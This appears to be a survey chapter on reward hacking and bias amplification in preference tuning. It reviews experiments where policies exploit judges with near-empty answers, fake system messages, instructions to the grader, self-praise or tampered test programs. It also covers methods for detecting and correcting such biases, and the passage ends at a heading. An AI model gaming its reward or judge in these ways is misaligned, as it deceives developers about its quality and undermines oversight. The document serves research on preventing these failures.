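The main experiment used 36 GRPO runs and seven judges, five of them with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved maths problems, and the judge's verdict was its only reward. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish, announcements of reasoning, fake system messages, instructions to the grader, and claims of correctness in another language or wrapped in formatting code.

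The policy almost never wrote any of these patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of the answers with the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, at a different rate in each version. A judge accepted a given pattern equally often in all three versions, so the experiment could separate the effect of how often the policy wrote a pattern from the effect of how often the judge accepted it.

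Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. In all 12 runs where this happened, the first pattern to reach that level was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2, and neither in 5.

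No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached that level in these runs, so a pattern apparently had to earn about two rewards per step at the start to spread within the 300 steps of training. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result from Huang and colleagues, whose two judges were among the seven. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and an announcement of reasoning on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Lyu and colleagues have not shown that exposure caused the difference Huang and colleagues found, because they used a smaller policy with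 planted patterns.

The 12 successful predictions also came from only three starting policies, and the planted patterns made up about a quarter of each policy's fine-tuning examples. The researchers addressed both problems with six more runs. For each run, they fine-tuned a new version of the policy with two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure spread first, within the predicted range of steps.

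In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. In three of them, exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern would spread first. Blocking the pattern that had spread first in an earlier run helped little, because another pattern spread only 10 or 20 steps later than the blocked one had.

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a GRPO group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can score above the group's average. The pattern that exploits the judge's worst flaw can therefore eventually become dominant, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

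### Why did it happen only on hard prompts?

The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before tuning. It never did so on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

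Part of the reason is the way GRPO normalises scores within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, scoring them 1 and the rest 0, each accepted answer has a normalised score, or advantage, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.5. On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only answer in its group that gets any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. Early in training, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

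Whether training reinforces a pattern also depends on how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers. Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers early in training, so this pattern would do far better than average. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, so the pattern would do slightly worse than average and training would discourage it.

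Lyu and colleagues build this comparison into a second score:

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The numerator is the covariance between the pattern and the reward, similar to the one in Shapira and colleagues' theorem. The second score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mostly because it was low for patterns that were common on easy problems but didn't spread there.

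Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the hard and easy sets also had different proportions of problems from two sources. The researchers did not repeat the comparison within a single source.

### Planting the bias in the judge

Near-empty answers are easy to spot once someone looks for them, but if a judge overrates a certain phrase or tone, it is much harder to tell whether a rising score means better answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that deals with this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge model grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and another adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The policy is trained on the total, but the researchers record both parts, so they can see when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls.

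Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about health. In each run, they gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a polite closing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of prompt set and feature.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
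|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each set of prompts, the policy began exploiting features with higher odds ratios earlier, perhaps because training reinforced those features along with the good answers that contained them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

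Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly. The odds ratio also ignores how common a feature was initially, which is one of the two things exposure measures. The CHERRL paper suggests that two combinations, polite closings in instruction-following and fixed layouts in health answers, showed no exploitation because those features were rare. Those runs were not extended to see whether exploitation would eventually begin.

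The model began exploiting the bonus earlier when the bonus was larger. For particular words in health answers, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. Once exploitation had begun, most features spread rapidly. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

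Policies that exploited the bonus also did worse at their task. On HealthBench, the untuned model scored 42.8, and training without the bonus raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the untuned model. The policies rewarded for particular words and polite closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training. A real judge's bias may do less damage, since the bonus was worth half the full range of the rubric score.

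Because the researchers knew roughly when exploitation began, they could test an AI agent that looks for it in training logs. The agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric scores or the name of the rewarded feature. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began.

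The best version of the agent missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. It came within 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late to detect the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. A general coding agent built on the same model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time found nothing in three of the six runs.

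The agent was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. In the health run that rewarded particular words, it cited the right phrase as evidence but labelled the problem as growing length. The test also does not show how often the agent raises false alarms, because the policy had exploited the bonus in every run the agent examined. The agent read the logs after training had finished, so it may not be able to give a developer useful warning during a run.

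### Does it happen without planted flaws?

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the 14 patterns occurred naturally far too rarely for the model to learn to exploit them. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the untuned policy fitted any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted every such answer, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that spread first. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

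But the policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues learned to submit near-empty answers although nobody had planted any. Other policies may write such answers more often, and longer training gives those answers more chances to earn a reward. Bad examples can also enter fine-tuning data by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models a maths task in which they could cheat by tampering with the test program. When just 1% of the fine-tuning examples copied from another model contained cheating, the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

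How often a policy cheats at the start does not by itself determine how soon cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their answers. Drawing more answers per prompt made policies reach that point sooner. Moving from easy prompts to hard ones made cheating worse, so a developer cannot assume that starting with easy problems will protect against it.

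The crudest flaws may be disappearing from newer judges. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems but almost nothing else. The other accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, and the researchers did not train against it because no pattern had enough exposure to spread.

Judges still have subtler blind spots, which a policy can exploit with answers that look like ordinary attempts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions without planting any flaws, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

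With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of criteria that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The panel can make mistakes too, but a criterion counted as rejected only if all three panel models rejected it.

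The judges made three kinds of errors, each about a third of the total. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In the second, it only implied something the criterion required it to state. In the third, it discussed the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

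A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked leading models to compare answers without a rubric, they preferred the untuned model's answers to those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

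## How can an amplified bias be detected?

If a model expresses doubt less often after preference tuning, it may have learned more, or the preference signal may reward confident answers whether or not they are right. To tell these explanations apart, developers need to test the labels, the reward model and the policy separately.

### In the labels

The simplest method is to list some suspect features, measure them in both answers of each preference pair, and use a regression to predict which answer was preferred. Sharma and colleagues did this with 23 features. A regression can separate the effects of the listed features from one another, but it can't measure the effects of features that aren't on the list.

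*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features without starting from a list. An embedding model turns each answer in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then learns 32 features from which it can reconstruct these differences, using about four for each pair. Because each pair uses so few features, each feature tends to match something a person would recognise, such as the use of emojis.

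A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not correlate with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

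The team applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance by 14 points. But in PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics, asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points.

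In Community Alignment, answers lost 34 points for emphasising environmental sustainability, an effect that few people would have thought to test for. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in answers where it is relevant.

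Movva and colleagues also tested whether the Chatbot Arena votes against refusals affect a trained reward model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 8.9% before the change and 25% for guessing, and its other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than the regression because the researchers changed only the labels. This effect may also explain why Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that tuning on Chatbot Arena data made models less safe.

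On average, the 32 features accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the method would probably miss a preference for answers that are persuasive but wrong.

A dataset can reveal a preference for a trait only if the two answers differ in that trait. The answers in PRISM often differ in whether they engage with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ more in subject matter. If both answers in every pair were equally confident, the labels would show no preference for confidence. The reward model might still prefer confident answers, because Christian and colleagues found that a reward model can keep the preferences of the language model it started from.

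Another approach is to infer written rules from the labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show each pair of answers and its label to a language model, and ask it for principles that would explain the choice. They group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then judges, for every pair in the dataset, whether each remaining principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant. The final list contains the principles that reproduce the most labels.

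To look for biases, researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs of answers, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of the relevant labels in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. Preferring neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to prefer the opposite.

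Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. With their own method, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The latter also did not detect the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. But on a dataset about safety, when they put both sets of features into one regression, more of the principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* remained significant than features from their own method.

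Neither method shows why raters made their choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well. This limitation matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because a model can learn a coincidental pattern as easily as a real reason.

### In the reward model

A developer can test a reward model directly with counterfactual pairs. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 rankings, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

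One way to test for a bias against uncertainty is to put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions on maths, reasoning and general knowledge. Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 22.6 to 30.6 points for the recent models and 9.4 for the DeBERTa model, which was already close to guessing and so had less accuracy to lose.

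The length test used school maths problems. It compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a version of the correct solution that a language model had expanded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution. The last two columns show the results after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
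|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length, so its 83.7% result reflects a preference for long answers. The newer models prefer short answers, probably because their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long ones. A developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias. The expanded solutions may have been tedious to read, but that hardly justifies choosing a wrong answer.

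The reward models also had a position bias. Their accuracy changed when the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D in a multiple-choice question. For the DeBERTa model on maths questions, the standard deviation in accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points. For the recent models, it ranged from 0.8 to 17.2 points, depending on the model and subject.

### What does a linear probe remove?

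The correction in the table relies on a linear probe, which looks for a feature as a direction in the model's internal activity. As a reward model finishes reading an answer, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, h, from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged h over answers with a feature, such as wordiness, and subtracted the average over answers without it. Scaled to length one, the difference is the direction p. They then removed that direction from h before the model calculated its score:

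$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. For example, suppose h has two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, and the score is the first minus 0.2 times the second. A long correct answer with h = (3, 8) scores 1.4, which is lower than the 1.8 for a short wrong answer with h = (2, 1). Removing the wordiness direction sets the second number to zero, so the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one scores 2.

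The results were less clean in real models, but the method worked well for some biases. After the researchers removed the hedging direction, the average penalty for hedging was within 4 points of zero in all five models. The difference between short and long solutions shrank from 25 points to 6 for the AllenAI model, but changed much less for Skywork-Llama. The DeBERTa model's position bias on maths fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama's position bias on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

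Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model preferred. Ideally, it would prefer high confidence on questions it could answer correctly and low confidence on the others. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. Skywork-Llama's preference for confidence had apparently contained information about which questions it could answer correctly.

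This problem is worse for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but the models also accepted correct suggestions less often. On one collection of reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen 8B followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16%. When the model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57% to 17%.

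To find out why, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the same internal numbers to tell warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77 for the five models, where 0.5 is chance. For telling long solutions from short ones, the AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00, and for three of the models it fell below 0.61 once the researchers removed a single direction. A probe can therefore detect agreement, but it cannot reliably identify mistaken agreement, which depends on whether the user is right.

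The researchers also found a bias towards the style of particular models. For 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, they measured how typical each answer was of each of ten models, compared with the other nine. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average size of the correlation across all ten models was only about 0.1. The researchers didn't rewrite the answers to change their style alone, so some of the correlation may reflect quality.

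The paper classes style, like sycophancy, as too complex for a linear correction, because style is entangled with content. The evidence is weaker for style than for sycophancy. A classifier could detect style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, but removing one direction lowered this to about 0.54 in four of the five models. The result for position, which the paper classes as simple, was similar.

### In the policy

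A biased reward model may have little effect on a policy that rarely produces the feature, so the policy needs its own test. Best-of-N is a cheap place to start. A developer draws, say, 64 answers to each prompt from the base policy, scores them and records which have the feature. These answers are enough to estimate the result for every smaller N. If k is an answer's rank, counting from the lowest score, the chance that it is the best of n answers drawn at random from the 64 is

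$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{64}{n}$$

The feature's expected rate at best-of-n is the sum of these chances over all the answers that have the feature. If the rate climbs steadily from n = 1 to n = 64, the reward model favours the feature among answers the policy actually gives. If the rate stays flat, there is little to amplify at this level of optimisation, though stronger optimisation might find rarer answers.

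A test for bias has to compare answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers best-of-N chooses among. Pooling answers across prompts can make a correction look more effective than it is. *One Bias After Another* tested the length correction proposed in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025). Across pooled prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the length direction with a probe reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04.

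During training, the developer can measure the same feature at regular checkpoints. Exposure can help identify which known flaw to watch, and an agent that reads the training logs may find one that nobody has listed. If the feature rises, the developer needs a comparison run to find the cause, because the training algorithm or the computing set-up can also change how a model writes. Lamparth and colleagues could attribute rising confidence to their length penalty only because they had also trained without it.

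### Correcting a comparison for length and style

Win rates can hide a bias if the judge shares it. One solution is to estimate what the win rate would be without the suspect feature. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They predict the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

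$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi_m d_x\Big)$$

Here θ_m measures the model's strength against the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. d_x measures the difficulty of the instruction, and φ_m and ψ_m measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function levels off, so extra length brings smaller and smaller gains. After fitting the regression, the researchers set ΔL to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if a model is as strong as the baseline, φ_m is 1 and its answers are one standard deviation longer, it wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after.

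To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still lost more often, perhaps because they left out something useful. Open models tuned with RLHF fell the most places in the rankings after the correction, which would make sense if their developers had optimised for a benchmark that rewarded length.

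LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for the human votes in Chatbot Arena. The rankings there already came from a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model a strength. LMSYS, the group behind the website, added terms for differences in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big)$$

Each z_k is the difference between the two answers in one style feature (length, headings, lists or bold text), divided by the two answers' total for that feature and then normalised. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the style coefficients c_k together with the models' strengths, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

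Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. In any regression on labels, a large effect for one feature may similarly be due to another that the researcher did not measure.

After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

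These corrections can remove deserved credit. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better. The regression cannot separate the effect of the extra length from that of the reasoning. A fall in a model's corrected score therefore shows that its wins were correlated with length or formatting, but not that the wins were undeserved or that preference tuning caused the style.

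### In a finished model

People outside the company usually have only the finished model, but they can ask it the same question with opposite opinions from the user, or compare its answers with those of other models. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes a way to compare models without choosing the features first. As with preference pairs, a sparse autoencoder finds features that differ between two sets of text, here the outputs of two models. In one comparison, Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models.

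Such a difference might come from pre-training, supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. To find out which, researchers need models saved at each stage, as Yang and colleagues had. Access to a model's internal activity does not always help. For example, a probe of Wen and colleagues' programming model failed.

Williams and colleagues' therapy model looked normal on standard sycophancy tests, so anyone auditing a finished model needs prompts from situations where the training signal was likely to be wrong.

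### Can a benchmark score predict the policy?

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. A model can score well on them and still have a strong bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Skywork-Llama scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2, the highest of the five models, yet hedging a correct answer lowered its accuracy by 27.1 points. Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated this penalty but changed the benchmark score by only 0.1 points, so a developer relying on the benchmark could not have distinguished the biased version from the corrected one.

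Rankings also leave out the size of the score gaps, which affects training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the optimisation pressure by the same constant. In the muscle example, raising the score gap from 0.5 points to 2 would not change any comparison, so the benchmark score would stay the same. But agreement after exact tuning at β = 1 would rise from 41% to 76%.

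Removing the hedging direction from one of the Skywork reward models similarly shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. If a developer kept β the same, the corrected model would pull the policy much less strongly towards high scores. If a policy trained with it then hedged more, the weaker pull might be part of the reason.

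The policy's own answers can also differ from those in the benchmark. This may partly explain why benchmark scores were a poor guide to tuning in the experiment by Malik and colleagues.

More specific tests may better predict how a tuned model behaves. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs concise good answers with wordy worse ones, and reward models that did well on these pairs tended to train policies with less length bias. Frick, Li and colleagues checked the metrics in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* against models tuned with the reward models. Their benchmark has 2,555 prompts with known correct answers and 32 responses to each, so it can also show which of the 32 a reward model would pick.

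### A test to run

A developer with access to the base policy, the reward model and the preference pairs could run the following test for one suspected bias.

1. Define the feature and decide how to measure it. Check the measurement by hand on about 100 answers. Also choose some other features to track, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and measure correctness separately.
2. Collect at least 2,000 realistic prompts, including many where the feature would be a mistake. For a feature in about 38% of answers, one answer per prompt from each model gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference, roughly the size of the effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.
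3. Measure how often the base policy and the tuned policy produce the feature. If the rate has not risen, there is no amplification to explain on these prompts.
4. Draw 64 answers from the base policy to each of several hundred prompts, score them with the reward model and plot the feature's rate from best-of-1 to best-of-64. Look separately at prompts where the feature is appropriate and where it is not.
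5. Make counterfactual pairs that add the feature to correct answers and to wrong ones. Test for a penalty as well as a bonus, and record the size of the score gap as well as the winner.
6. Regress the labels on the feature, with length and the other tracked features included. If the reward model favours the feature but the labels do not, look for the cause in the reward model's base model or its training.
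7. Change only the suspect part of the signal, for instance by relabelling the pairs that favour the feature, and train again. Match the spread of the scores to the original so that the optimisation pressure stays the same. If the feature becomes less common in the new policy, the signal was at least part of the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two starting policies, under best-of-N or actual training, because they prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot guarantee that a remedy works. The developer should therefore plot all the tracked features for the new policy, including those the change was not meant to affect.

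## Do the remedies remove a bias or move it elsewhere?

A developer who finds an amplified bias can change the preference data, correct the scores or limit how far the policy follows them. Researchers have proposed dozens of remedies, and many reduce the bias they target. Showing that the new policy is better overall is much harder. A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers may raise it another way, for instance by sounding more confident.

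### Changing the preference data

The simplest remedy is to give raters different instructions, but there is little evidence on how well this works. The closest case is HelpSteer, a dataset whose annotators rated several qualities of each answer separately, because reward models had been learning to treat length as a sign of helpfulness. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on reducing bias, point out that HelpSteer's tests compared whole training methods. The tests therefore do not isolate the effect of the separate ratings.

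Balancing the preference pairs, so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, has had mixed results. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, it helped on the Stack dataset, but on RLCD simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Bu and colleagues (2025) tried balancing on WebGPT, and their policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before preference tuning to 125 after. GPT-4o preferred this policy in 25% of comparisons and rejected it in 45%. Balancing may have removed information about quality along with the length bias.

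Developers can also fine-tune a model on synthetic examples. In an early remedy for sycophancy, Wei and colleagues used questions where the user's stated opinion has no bearing on the right answer. This makes the model agree with users less often but doesn't change the preference signal, so later preference tuning could undo much of the benefit. If this fine-tuning cut agreement in the muscle example from 30% to 10%, exact preference tuning at β = 8 would still raise it to 86%.

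Liu and colleagues (2025) instead add synthetic pairs to the reward model's training data. Some of these pair an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, and the mismatched answer is always labeled worse, however long or polished it is. Tuning with the new reward model raised a Gemma 2 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its answers shorter, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

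A more targeted method trains on ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when both have the same score. If a reward model gives the longer answer in a tie 2 extra points, its average loss on that pair is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal scores. Training on the tie therefore shrinks the bonus for length.

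A model learns nothing from a tie, a pair with no preferred answer, if it already gives both answers the same implicit reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, then add the ties whose implicit rewards differ most. They tested this by tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two tasks.

In the first task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The right choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but in the training data seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, also tended to favour the better hotel. In the second, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the safe response usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both patterns, so a model that relied on them would do badly.

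| Ties added | Hotel accuracy | Emoji accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On emojis, it took 500 selected ties to do so.

Moya and colleagues planted the biases themselves, so they could make perfect ties by swapping a few fields or deleting the emojis. Natural answers are harder to edit without changing their quality. Sycophancy poses a deeper problem. Ties could teach a model to ignore a warm tone, but a developer could not make a tie between an answer that endorses a factual error and one that corrects it, because the correction is always better.

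### Separating length from quality in the score

ODIN, a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discards the length output before tuning. The quality score had almost no correlation with length on held-out pairs. Policies tuned on it also outscored ordinary policies with answers of the same length.

Later tests were less favourable to ODIN. When Bu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary policy on WebGPT, ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, although its answers were a fifth shorter. Their own variant keeps the length score but varies its weight with the prompt. It won 37% and lost 28%, which suggests that some of the credit for length was deserved. Each result comes from a single training run.

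Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the scores of many answers against their lengths and fit a smooth curve. At each length, the curve comes from a straight line fitted to answers of similar length, with the closest counting most. The corrected score is

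$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat{f}(|y|)$$

where |y| is the answer's length and f̂ is the height of the curve at that length. Suppose that 100-word answers score 2 points on average and 300-word answers 3 points. A 300-word answer with 3.4 points then falls to 0.4, and a 100-word answer with 2.8 points falls to 0.8, so the shorter one now wins. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

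Across 33 reward models, the method raised the average RewardBench score by 2.9 points, compared with 2.2 for a flat penalty of 0.001 points per character. Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and one of the two reward models they tried.

| Scores used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | Average on eight benchmarks |
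|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Flat length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

Calibration improved the win rate by almost 10 points and recovered much of the loss on the benchmarks. The flat penalty did nearly as well here, but its strength has to suit the reward model. The same penalty had no effect on the AlpacaEval rankings from one reward model, whose scores were on a different scale.

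The method also assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the curve partly reflects their quality, and the correction subtracts some of that quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a setting that controls how much of the curve to subtract, but the developer has to choose the value.

### How large should a penalty for agreement be?

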